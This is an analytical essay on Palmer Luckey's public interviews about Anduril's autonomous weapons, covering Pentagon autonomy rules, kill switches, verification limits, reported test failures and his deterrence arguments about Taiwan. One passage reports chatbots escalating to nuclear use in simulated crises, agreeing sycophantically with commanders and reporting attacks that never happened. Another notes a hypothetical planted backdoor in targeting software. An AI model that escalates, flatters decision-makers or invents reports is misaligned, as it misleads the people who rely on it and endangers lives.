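# Palmer Luckey's interviews on AI weapons

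## Luckey, his company and the interviews

Palmer Luckey (born 1992) is an American entrepreneur who created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and later co-founded Anduril Industries, a company that makes drones, submarines and pilotless aircraft for the United States and its allies. For several years he has argued for such weapons in television profiles, lectures and long podcasts. He repeatedly makes three arguments: weapons should be able to choose their own targets, countries that own such weapons will have to fight fewer wars, and technology companies should build them and let elected governments decide how to use them.

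Luckey grew up in Long Beach, California, where his mother homeschooled him. As a teenager he worked in an Army-funded research center on Bravemind, a program that treated veterans' post-traumatic stress with virtual reality. He told Peter Robinson in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026) that he got the job by lying about his age. He started Oculus at 19, and Facebook bought it for $2 billion in 2014 and later fired him. Luckey blames a $9,000 gift he made in 2016 to a group that backed Donald Trump, but Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has denied that politics was the reason, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*. Luckey considered starting a company to fight obesity or fix the prison system, but chose weapons in 2017.

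Anduril, named after a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*, mostly develops products with its own money and then sells them to governments. One is Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that takes off, looks for a hostile drone and strikes it, or lands again if it finds none. The company also makes soldiers' headsets and equipment for jamming enemy electronics. Its software, Lattice, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and cameras, analyzes them with AI, and directs drones and other weapons faster than a human staff could. Luckey put the workforce at about 7,000 in May 2026. Mathews (2024), in *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back*, put Anduril's value at $14 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reported that by October 2026 an employee share sale valued it at about $90 billion, up from $61 billion in May, on 2025 revenue of $2.2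 billion. Investors are therefore paying about forty times a year's sales, which makes sense only if they expect governments to buy far more.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon sets its rules on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." "Engage" here means attack. The definition depends on whether a person or the machine selects the targets, however sophisticated the machine is. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses everything it attacks.

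A person steers a remotely piloted weapon over a radio link or a cable and decides when to fire. Software may steady the flight, but it does not select targets.

A weapon with a human in the loop can find and follow a target by itself, but it does not fire until a person approves the attack. The Pentagon's nearest category, "semi-autonomous", is somewhat wider because an operator may approve a whole group of targets at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one under the original approval.

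Other weapons attack unless a supervisor stops them. The supervisor has a kill switch (a means to stop the weapon after launch) but does not approve each attack. Specialists describe this person as "on the loop", and the Pentagon calls the weapon "operator-supervised". Under the directive, it still counts as an autonomous weapon despite the kill switch.

Operators cannot contact some weapons after launch, because the weapons carry no communications link, the enemy is jamming it, or a signal would reveal their position. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can find and attack targets without contact with an operator. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on enemy radars, arguably did the same in the early 1990s.

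One machine can belong to different classes depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can run a whole mission alone while a person watches. In practice, the operator makes the final decision on every attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites. So when Luckey or a journalist calls a product autonomous, the word may describe something the software could do but that no military lets it do.

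The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have described this standard as deliberately vague. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before any unit receives them. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attack are exempt from these approvals if they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not cover mines, which matters because Luckey often compares his products with land mines. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

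### The *60 Minutes* profile

Luckey's best-known interview was with *60 Minutes*, the CBS news program. The correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi recorded it in April 2025, and CBS broadcast it on 18 May. *Why Palmer Luckey thinks AI-powered, autonomous weapons are the future of warfare* (Alfonsi, 2025), the script published alongside the broadcast, includes Anduril's estimate that its government contracts would pass $6 billion by the end of 2025.

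Luckey demonstrated Lattice on a large screen in a conference room. CBS also saw a version of the Dive XL, a submarine the size of a school bus that Anduril says can travel 1,000 miles submerged. Australia had invested $58 million in it. Luckey stressed that nobody steers the submarine. He described sending it out for months to listen for particular sounds, with orders to run from one, hide from another and follow a third, all without communicating with anyone. The submarine in his example has a great deal of autonomy, but it uses it only for scouting. It doesn't select anything to attack, and the directive does not apply to it if it carries no weapons.

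The third exhibit was Fury, a jet with no cockpit. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, showed it in a hangar, the first time that any news outlet had seen it up close, as CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* recounts. Several Furies would fly ahead of a crewed fighter, detect enemies early and attack them, while the pilot behind acted as what Schimpf called a quarterback. Anduril had chosen a business-jet engine and landing gear that any American machine shop could make, so that factories could turn the aircraft out in large numbers. Schimpf called it "an autonomous fighter jet". The customer uses a more cautious word: the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes Fury and its competitor as semi-autonomous. (CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft, the Air Force's name for pilotless jets that accompany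 crewed ones.)

Fury had not flown when CBS filmed it, but it made its first flight that autumn. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and its rival General Atomics contracts to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July. By mid-September a Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, according to Newdick (2026) in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*.

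CBS's two online articles about the interview include two challenges from Alfonsi. She pointed out that the idea of autonomous arms scares some people, and Luckey answered that a weapon with no intelligence is scarier. When she then asked about AI going rogue, he called it "something to be aware of" and said he worried more about evil people with mediocre technology. Both questions were broad enough for him to pick the comparison that suited him.

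CBS reported Luckey's statement that all Anduril products have a kill switch, and it also reported on a submarine that spends months out of contact, but neither article includes an exchange about how a person would stop the submarine. The articles also include no exchange about how often Lattice misidentifies an object, or who outside the company has measured that. They quote António Guterres, the UN secretary general, who wants international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but only as background, and Luckey did not have to answer him point by point.

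### Reading the interviews

The profile is one of more than a dozen substantial appearances by Luckey. An early one, Walker's *Palmer Luckey — Science (Non)fiction*, opened with the influence of science fiction on inventors. Bloomberg's *Palmer Luckey Wants to Be Silicon Valley's War King* (2024) was about his ambitions. Since then the subject has shifted toward public policy. Luckey's TED talk, *The AI arsenal that could stop World War III*, presented AI weapons as a way to prevent war. Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026) reported Luckey's view that government, not companies, should control AI. SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026) and Hegarty's Australian television interview, *US weapons maker says Putin was one of the first to grasp* (2026), followed within months.

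| Date | Program or event | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | Podcast | Joseph Walker | Science fiction and invention |
| May 2024 | *The Circuit*, Bloomberg | Emily Chang | His ambitions for Anduril |
| October 2024 | Pepperdine University | Jim Gash, the university's president | Why wars start; AI in weapons |
| 2025 | *The Shawn Ryan Show* | Shawn Ryan | Long podcast on his career and Anduril |
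| April 2025 | TED | Bilawal Sidhu (questions) | AI weapons and deterrence |
| May 2025 | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Sharyn Alfonsi | Anduril's autonomous weapons |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg Tech | Bloomberg | Interview at Anduril's headquarters |
| October 2025 | *The Joe Rogan Experience* | Joe Rogan | Long podcast on Anduril and technology |
| March 2026 | Axios | Axios | Who should control military AI |
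| April 2026 | *SpyCast*, International Spy Museum | Sasha Ingber | Technology for intelligence work |
| May 2026 | *Uncommon Knowledge*, Hoover Institution | Peter Robinson | Military procurement, China, AI |
| August 2026 | *60 Minutes Australia* | Adam Hegarty | AI in warfare |
| November 2026 | DealBook Summit, *The New York Times* | Andrew Ross Sorkin | Cyberattacks and preparing for disaster |

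These interviews are good evidence of what Luckey argues but much weaker evidence about weapons, wars and budgets. CBS edited its interview. One article puts an ellipsis between the land mine comparison and his remark that the real choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones, while the other prints the same two remarks with only "he said" between them. Readers can't reconstruct the conversation from either version. The Hoover transcript includes a correction that a television editor could easily have cut. Luckey told Robinson that Fury had gone from contract to first flight in 556 days, the fastest new fighter program ever, then immediately qualified the claim, saying "That's not quite true." He had found a Korean War program that might have been as quick.

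Long interviews have their own weakness, because a friendly host may not press the guest. Pepperdine's event opened with a trailer for Anduril and closed with the offer of a leather-bound *Lord of the Rings*, which Luckey declined. Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Palmer Luckey and the Future of American Power*, wished good luck to "anyone trying to get in his way". Robinson told Luckey on stage that he was warm, funny and articulate, but did ask one hard question. He read out a warning by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides meet. Luckey replied that engineers can build software that responds the same way every time. Robinson went on to his last question without raising the obvious objection that predictable software on one side does not make the fight predictable, since the enemy's software is unknown.

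Luckey also has money at stake, and he says so. When Robinson asked whether a $1.5 trillion defense budget was too much, Luckey joked that he could not say yes because he might then get less of it. His forecasts can also match what Anduril sells. Novak (2025), in *Palmer Luckey Wants to Take War Underground*, quoted his prediction that the defining domain of national defense will be underground, an idea Luckey admitted nobody agrees with. Five months later he listed subterranean warfare among Anduril's product lines. Remarks that go against his financial interest deserve more weight, such as his concession to Robinson that Anduril's way of doing business would not work for aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons.

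Luckey made his most damaging remark about his own reliability at Pepperdine. He had studied journalism, and he told Gash that someone had recently asked whether he still thought like a journalist. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* reported his answer: "Absolutely not, I'm a propagandist." He went on to say that he would twist the truth, and would present only his own version if that brought people to believe what he needed them to believe. In context, the propagandist line sounds like a quip about a career he had left. Still, readers have no reason to assume he has mentioned the evidence against his claims, though his remarks do not make any particular claim false.

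Outsiders cannot check some of Luckey's claims. He told Robinson that Anduril keeps a second showroom that only government visitors may enter. At the DealBook Summit, he hinted that there was more to a run of computer outages than the public knew, although officials had denied a cyberattack, according to Technopolis News' *Palmer Luckey doesn't deny he's a doomsday prepper* (2026). The most important claims that outsiders cannot check are about accuracy. Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology ethics and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told CNN Business that no one really knows Anduril's error rates for misidentifying things without testing the system. Stanford CIS's *Palmer Luckey's second act* reprinted his comment.

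At Hoover, after dismissing Kissinger's fear, Luckey told anyone who distrusted him to take his words "with a pound of salt", since he was the one making billions, and to ask the people in the military who have to use these weapons. He named the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which was already flying Fury and working out how to fight with it. Its members know the aircraft far better than most critics do and can say whether it works. But because they are developing tactics for it, they are not neutral judges of whether such weapons should exist.

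## Whether weapons should choose their own targets

### From "human in the loop" to "killer robots"

In August 2022 Luckey gave a free public talk in Sydney to recruit engineers for Anduril's new Australian arm. The first question was about the risks of weapons whose software makes its own decisions. Luckey answered that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop", and that its software would make no life-or-death decision "without a person who's directly responsible for that happening". Earlier that evening he had predicted wars with perhaps billions of robots, far too many for people to pilot one by one. Scott-Stevenson (2022), a media researcher who wrote about the talk, thought the promise was hard to reconcile with the prediction. The two are compatible, because a robot can fly itself and still need a person's approval to fire. But if thousands of robots find targets in the same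 hour, the people who approve attacks may not be able to keep up.

Luckey's co-founder Trae Stephens was more definite six months later. In Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), he told the journalist Kara Swisher that "you want a human in the loop" for such decisions. He said that people want someone to answer for a mistake, and that it is unclear whom to blame when a machine makes one.

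After the Pepperdine talk in October 2024, Slashdot's *Anduril Founder Luckey* (2024) reported that Luckey had contradicted his co-founder and endorsed fully autonomous weapons. The remarks Gizmodo quoted are narrower. In them he attacked critics who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, but he did not say that Anduril had given up human approval. At TED six months later, Luckey said "I love killer robots". He rejected the rule that a robot should never pull the trigger and proposed judging each weapon separately, partly by asking whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force". More recently, when asked whether companies should make offensive weapons with no human in the loop, he replied with questions, including "What defines no human in the loop?" Current Affairs' *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile essay, answers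 that two categories can differ even when the line between them is blurred. That is right, and the Pentagon has a one-sentence definition of an autonomous weapon.

Luckey's wording changed, but his view may have stayed the same. He spoke of responsibility in both 2022 and 2025. In Sydney he said "human in the loop" meant that someone is responsible, which is weaker than the usual meaning, that someone approves each attack. Still, his Sydney audience heard a promise about everything Anduril would ever make, and he did not repeat it at TED when the interviewer asked him directly about autonomy in killing.

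A person can be responsible for an attack without approving it. An officer who orders a minefield is responsible for it, though nobody approves each explosion. The same could be true of an officer who launches a hundred drones, if the officer can predict roughly what they will do. But if a drone that identified ambulances correctly in every test then hits one, the officer has followed the rules and the engineers have met their specification, which again raises Stephens's question about blame. Holding someone responsible for attacks they didn't individually approve therefore depends on knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes, and in what conditions.

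### The land mine and the school bus

Luckey points out that for thousands of years people have used weapons that kill without anyone deciding to kill at that moment, such as pit traps, spike traps and, later, mines. He says the real choice is therefore between smart weapons, which can tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor, and dumb ones like mines, which can't. In his view, refusing to put AI in weapons deserves no moral credit.

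Luckey's history is sound. At TED he also cited missiles that home in on radars and the Aegis system, which can fire from American destroyers without a human command. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants Congress to regulate these weapons, agrees in an April 2026 paper that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old. But long use does not make a weapon acceptable. About 160 states belong to the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, largely because they go off whether a soldier or a child steps on them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European states near Russia decided in 2025 to leave. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, the kind Luckey describes, so armies may still lay them, and a version that spared buses would be an improvement.

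Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons leaves out smart weapons that need a person's approval to attack. If software can recognize a bus, it can also send the picture to an operator. In Stephens's description of Anduril's Altius drone, the operator sees the target and then turns the drone from a scout into a bomb. Luckey objected at TED that large wars do not allow one person per machine. That rules out a pilot for every drone, but approving attacks takes far fewer people. ARI wants the law to guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defense and waivers for commanders. Even if a hundred aircraft each found a target every minute, a very fast pace, nine people could give each request five seconds.

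Five seconds of attention may not help much. ARI itself warns that tired or hurried supervisors start to approve whatever the machine proposes. Luckey conceded a similar problem on SpyCast when Sasha Ingber asked about soldiers who rely on Anduril's headset. If it marks enemies correctly 99 percent of the time, he said, a soldier may stop watching for the remaining 1 percent. He called this a huge challenge for training. So human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though it still gives someone a chance to notice the bus.

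The mine comparison also suits some weapons much better than others. A mine attacks whatever drives over it, so recognition software can only reduce the number of victims. A drone that searches a district for tanks attacks nothing until its software identifies one, so a mistake can harm someone who would otherwise have been safe. Luckey's example is therefore a good argument for AI that stops a weapon from attacking, but a much weaker one for AI that decides when to attack.

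Luckey made a better comparison at Pepperdine, where he said that without AI that can strike precisely through Russian or Chinese jamming, Western forces would have to use larger bombs and kill more bystanders. A more accurate weapon does need less explosive, but a person could still choose its target, so the argument supports using AI to guide weapons more than letting it choose their targets.

A missile strike on the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in 2026 is a hard case for both sides. A US Tomahawk hit a girls' elementary school and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military inquiry found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause, according to an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. The coordinates were more than ten years out of date.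 As of 26 March 2026, nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the Pentagon was still investigating whether its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, had contributed.

Luckey could fairly point out that a Tomahawk flies where people send it. Human control did not save the children, and a missile that recognized a playground might have turned away. But a school is much harder to recognize than a tank, since the same building can be a barracks one year and a school the next. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter NPR interviewed, said that AI drawing on an old database cannot correct outdated entries unless someone also has it check other sources, such as public maps. Staff could run that check before launch without an autonomous weapon. But they would need time to read the results, and American and Israeli forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours.

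### Jamming and the kill switch

Luckey argues that if a smart weapon needs human permission to strike, the enemy can block the request. On SpyCast he said an enemy could jam the radio link, blow up the control center, or send a few people to cut fiber-optic cables in Nevada. If weapons can finish their missions alone, such sabotage gains the enemy little and may not be worth trying. ARI calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but adds that they are also a case against it, because nobody can recall a weapon that goes wrong while the link is down.

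Whether a weapon should finish its mission after losing contact depends on what finishing involves. A missile on its way to a bridge can still hit the bridge, and a person has approved that attack. A drone that finds the tank column it was sent to attack has left, and goes looking for other tanks, is choosing its own targets. Jamming is reason enough to let the missile continue. To defend the drone, Luckey would also have to show that it recognizes targets well enough and that abandoning the attack would be worse than occasionally hitting the wrong target.

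Autonomy also doesn't defeat every kind of jamming, because a drone without a pilot must still determine its location. Anduril's Ghost scouting drone struggled in Ukraine because Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

Luckey thinks that autonomy protects against hackers too. He told Ingber that he could launch an AI fighter jet with no radios, and then nobody could reprogram it in flight without climbing up to it and plugging in a cable. He admitted that a disloyal employee could plant code beforehand, for instance to make anyone holding up a certain QR code invisible to Anduril's cameras. An enemy may be able to deceive the jet without an employee's help, because it still has sensors, and researchers have long known that carefully made patterns can fool image-recognition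 software.

CBS News reported that a human operator can use a kill switch on any Anduril weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the jet with no radios. Both can be true if the jet is only hypothetical, as "I could" suggests, and the aircraft Anduril sells carry receivers. They can also be true of one aircraft at different times, since the switch works until the enemy jams the radio or the operators turn the radio off. But once an aircraft without a receiver is in the air, people can stop it only by shooting it down.

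Engineers can reduce the conflict, but their options have drawbacks. A radio that only receives would let a commander recall the jet without giving away its position, but the enemy could jam it and hackers could try to use it. A timer or a boundary on the map can end a mission, but no person makes that decision at the time. Designers could make the jet turn back whenever it stops receiving a signal to continue, but then any jammer could send it home. The submarine that Luckey described to CBS could come up for orders on a schedule, but its kill switch might then take days to work. When the link fails, a weapon either carries on with nobody able to intervene or stops, which lets an enemy defeat it by jamming.

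### Determinism, verification and recognition

At the Hoover Institution event, Luckey answered Kissinger's warning about AI fighters by claiming that the software can be deterministic and "formally verifiable", even when it is based on AI. He guessed that Kissinger was thinking of language models like ChatGPT, which do random things and hallucinate.

Software is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a written specification for every input the specification covers. Testing cannot prove this, because testers try only some of the inputs.

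Determinism is the easier of the two to achieve. A trained neural network is a long, fixed calculation, and much of the variety in a chatbot's answers comes from a random draw that its makers add to the choice of each word. But a deterministic network that mistakes a fishing boat for a destroyer will repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same image, and so will every copy in the fleet. Aegis, which Luckey cites as a precedent, runs on fixed if-then rules, as does the Patriot missile system. ARI notes that such systems have still caused tragic accidents, although engineers could trace the cause afterwards. Engineers often can't do this with a neural network, because it learns its rules from examples and nobody writes them down. A network can also give wrong answers with full confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which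 would do badly in Germany or Russia.

Researchers can prove some things about neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University examined small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs included distance, speed and heading, so the team could write down what the network should advise in a given situation and then prove that it always did. Newer tools can handle larger networks that classify images, but they typically prove only that slight changes to a particular picture will not change the label, which may still be wrong. To prove that a network recognizes destroyers, someone would first have to define a destroyer in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how to do that. Luckey's claim is therefore plausible for software that keeps Fury within safe speeds and altitudes, but not for software that identifies what Fury's sensors detect.

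On recognition, Luckey argued that a destroyer has a distinctive heat signature, outline, wake and pattern of radio emissions, and said he would bet his life that nothing his system identified as a destroyer was a fishing boat. He is probably right, because several independent sensors would all have to be wrong and the two vessels differ enormously in size. But he chose an easy comparison, as he did with the bus and the tank. It is far harder to tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is not, or a truck full of ammunition from a truck full of refugees. Those cases depend on what people are doing or what a truck is carrying, and better sensors help only a little.

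### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* and a Reuters investigation the same week provided some evidence about Anduril's reliability. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside. In August, a mechanical fault damaged a Fury's engine before a planned flight, and one of the company's anti-drone systems caused a fire that year. In November, the Air Force released an Altius over Florida and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

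The Defense Post reported that Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the company deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits. Luckey, who was angrier, said the fire had burned 0.0002 percent of the test site and that the Marine base Camp Pendleton has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025).

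The company has a point, because engineers run tests to find faults. But Prior's reply gives no failure rate, and "hundreds of tests" is not enough to work one out. The engine fault is also not evidence of whether Lattice misidentifies targets. The boats are more revealing. They stopped when something went wrong, but press accounts in OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), a database entry with AI-written summaries, describe the stopped boats as a hazard to other vessels. A kill switch would create the same hazard in a crowded sea.

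Failures in Ukraine matter more because the jamming there is real. The OECD entry includes reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril drones because the drones crashed and were vulnerable. But DroneXL (2025) reported that Britain had ordered another £30 million worth of Altius drones for Ukraine's navy, and that the British defense ministry said the navy was satisfied with them. The ministry was defending its own purchase, so its statement is weak evidence. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. Luckey told SpyCast that faults mostly turn up in tests but sometimes reach the field, where Anduril can send out corrections every night.

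### Evil people and rogue machines

Luckey has ranked the dangers of AI in much the same order for four years. In Sydney he said that autonomy could do "really spooky things" but that he worried much more about very evil people with very basic AI. In 2024 his greater worry was still "dumb AI being used by evil people", according to Pepperdine University's *Palmer Luckey Receives President's Award for Excellence in Freedom* (2024), and he told CBS much the same in 2025. At Hoover in 2026 he warned of bioweapons tailored to kill particular ethnic groups or even families, and of AI-designed bacteria that destroy food reserves. He put a conscious machine that pursues its own interests "way down the list" because he thinks it is a long way off.

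Luckey may be right that an engineered disease could kill more people than any malfunctioning drone, but his ranking compares wicked people with a wicked machine and omits software that does harm without being conscious or hostile. There is already evidence of that danger. Researchers at King's College London put Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini into simulated nuclear crises, and the models resorted to tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, as NPR's host told Manson. An adviser to the US military had warned Manson that chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is asking, so they may tell a commander who wants to strike that it is a good idea. Manson had also come across cases in which chatbots reported attacks that never happened.

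A simulation differs from a war, and Luckey can reply that Fury does not use a chatbot to fly. His distinction between the two kinds of AI is fair, but armies use both. The US government has said it will keep AI out of its nuclear controls, yet in the Iran war its forces used Claude inside Maven, where it can help plan operations and match weapons to targets.

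## Whether AI weapons prevent wars

Luckey opened his TED talk in April 2025 with an imaginary war. China attacks Taiwan without warning and destroys its air bases and command centers before the island can fire a shot. The United States joins in with too few ships and planes, and runs out of precision weapons after eight days. Taiwan falls within weeks. Later he described the same invasion with autonomous weapons already in the region. Drones take off within seconds to intercept bombers and missiles, uncrewed submarines and warships attack from unexpected directions, and no Chinese soldier gets ashore. Luckey hopes China will foresee this second outcome and decide not to invade.

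Luckey argues that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win. In his view, the United States has too few weapons and too few people for a long war with China, so China may think it would win. He thinks autonomy would ease both shortages. He told CBS News that one person could command 100 aircraft. Ordinary factories could also make cheap autonomous weapons in huge numbers. Allies with enough of these weapons would become "prickly porcupines", visibly armed well enough that attackers would leave them alone.

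### From Ukraine to the gun store

In 2024 Luckey mostly talked about Ukraine. He told Michigan Public (2024) that Anduril had equipment there from the second week of the war, and Slashdot quoted him saying at Pepperdine that getting involved earlier could have made "a really big difference". On SpyCast in 2026, he said he had met President Volodymyr Zelensky before the invasion, when Ukraine wanted to buy border-surveillance equipment, but the State Department thought Russia was bluffing. If the equipment Ukraine went without was for surveillance, his regret does little to support the argument that AI weapons deter war. Sensors would have shown Ukraine the Russian troops gathering, but they would have given Vladimir Putin little reason to expect defeat.

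By 2025, Luckey was discussing Taiwan and mass production. He told an audience at National Taiwan University that success in war now depends on applying new technologies "in the largest numbers" (Luckey, 2025).

In 2026 he told SpyCast that Americans do not have "another D-Day in us", meaning that they lack the will to free another country with their own soldiers, even in a good cause. He thought a Chinese invasion of Hawaii might change that. He argued that the United States should therefore stop being the world's police and become its gun store, arming people who are willing to fight for themselves. He had made the gun store comparison on CBS a year earlier. At the Hoover Institution event he added that a store has to deliver on time, keep goods in stock and remember that customers can also buy from China or Russia. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him calling his own company, Anduril,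 "kind of the gun store of our allies and partners".

The "gun store" policy, under which America would only sell weapons, differs from the one Luckey described at TED. In both versions of his Taiwan story American forces fight China, whereas under the gun store policy Taiwan would fight alone. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, reports on a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026, run 24 times at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing, although the Americans typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft.

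American forces in the game used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week, so Luckey's figure of eight days is realistic. But Taiwan usually did not fall in the game, as it does in his scenario, even without the weapons he sells. The game gave Taiwan roughly the forces it was expected to have, so it does not prove that a much better armed Taiwan would also lose if it fought alone. However, the players could not resupply Taiwan once the fighting began, so a gun store would have to deliver its weapons before the war.

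### Car factories and a thousand ships

Luckey thinks the United States can build enough weapons if engineers design them for the factories it already has. In a lecture reported in Defence Connect's *Stop building the Batmobile*, he said American forces fire some critical missiles "thousands of times faster than they can be manufactured". Defence Connect's *Luckey forecasts next war will be won on transformed civilian manufacturing* reports that he had told Joe Rogan in October 2025 that the United States won the Second World War mostly by taking over old factories. He said China would be thrilled to destroy American carmakers partly for that reason. Terrill's *Anduril’s Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 he wanted missiles that car factories can make and aircraft that tractor factories can make. The Pentagon had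 just made him co-leader, with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, of a 120-day study of future weapons.

In his TED talk, Luckey gave the example of Ford, which built a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes. Ford reached that pace at Willow Run, an enormous new plant that the government paid for, about three years after construction began. This is a better argument for preparing early than for expecting a car factory to switch to missiles in the middle of a short war, especially since missiles need rocket motors and explosives that no carmaker produces.

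Mass production may also help China more than the United States. Luckey says China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, and he told Robinson that the Chinese get about ten times as much for each dollar. If wars are won by whoever fields new technology in the largest numbers, China has the advantage. Luckey answers that Americans are still far ahead at inventing things. That lead may not last long in a drone war, where each side captures and copies the other's equipment.

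Luckey has a better answer in Taiwan's geography. To invade, China would have to carry an army across about 100 miles of open water in large ships. Taiwan could stop the invasion by sinking enough of them, using far fewer weapons than China owns. A blockade would be harder to defeat this way, since China would not need to land anyone.

Luckey said at TED that AI is "the only possible way" to keep up with China's numbers. Opinio Juris' *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025) criticizes defense companies for presenting masses of expendable autonomous weapons as the only way to win. Taiwan could also buy more sea mines, ordinary anti-ship missiles and concrete shelters for its aircraft. None of these needs software that chooses targets over a wide area, though they would not solve America's shortage of people.

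Because of that shortage, Luckey says in the Hoover interview that he wants a US Navy of a thousand ships or more instead of about 300. Some would sail with nobody aboard, but more would have very small crews: 120 people on an aircraft carrier instead of 5,000, and 50 on a destroyer instead of a thousand. (American destroyers actually carry about 300.) Many would wait for war in dry dock, or inside a wrapper filled with argon gas. He calls this the "Twinkie ship", after the snack cake that supposedly never goes stale. He expects the really interesting parts of the plan to take about ten years.

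The savings could be large, because crews and upkeep make up much of a navy's cost. But the US Navy planned a core crew of 40 for its littoral combat ships and later had to add sailors, because so few people could not keep up with the work. Engineers can update a ship's software on the day they take it out of storage, but its radios and sensors will be years old, and the enemy will have had those years to find ways around them. China would also have to believe that the ships work, and it could not see that from exercises if the ships stayed in storage.

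### What the attacker believes

The historian Geoffrey Blainey set out the theory that wars begin when two sides disagree about their relative strength in *The Causes of War* (1973). The theory implies that strength prevents a war only if the other side can see it, and Luckey agrees. "You want China to know that these types of things exist," he said of Anduril's weapons in QOSHE's *Hawaiian shirts, shorts and cutting-edge weapons* (2026).

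China can count aircraft carriers from space, but satellites don't show how well a drone's software recognizes a landing ship. If the United States revealed enough to prove how well the software works, Chinese engineers would learn how to fool the drone. Each side may then privately expect its own untested software to win, which makes war more likely by Luckey's own theory.

Countries can also fight when they agree about who is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a country may attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Luckey's five to ten years of rearmament would give China this reason to attack early. Any military buildup carries this risk, which is a reason to arm Taiwan quickly, not a reason to leave it unarmed.

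Luckey's argument also depends on opponents who weigh the costs of war. At Pepperdine he made an exception for jihadists, according to Gizmodo. On SpyCast he went much further and said that Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the two men his weapons are supposed to deter, don't necessarily rule "with just a calculator" and do what they think needs doing, whatever it costs their economies. He added that Russia probably did not know how bad its own stockpiles were in 2022, because thieves had sold the tires, fuel and night-vision equipment. A better-armed Ukraine might have made Putin hesitate, but it would not have corrected his opinion of his own army.

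### Fewer casualties and faster weapons

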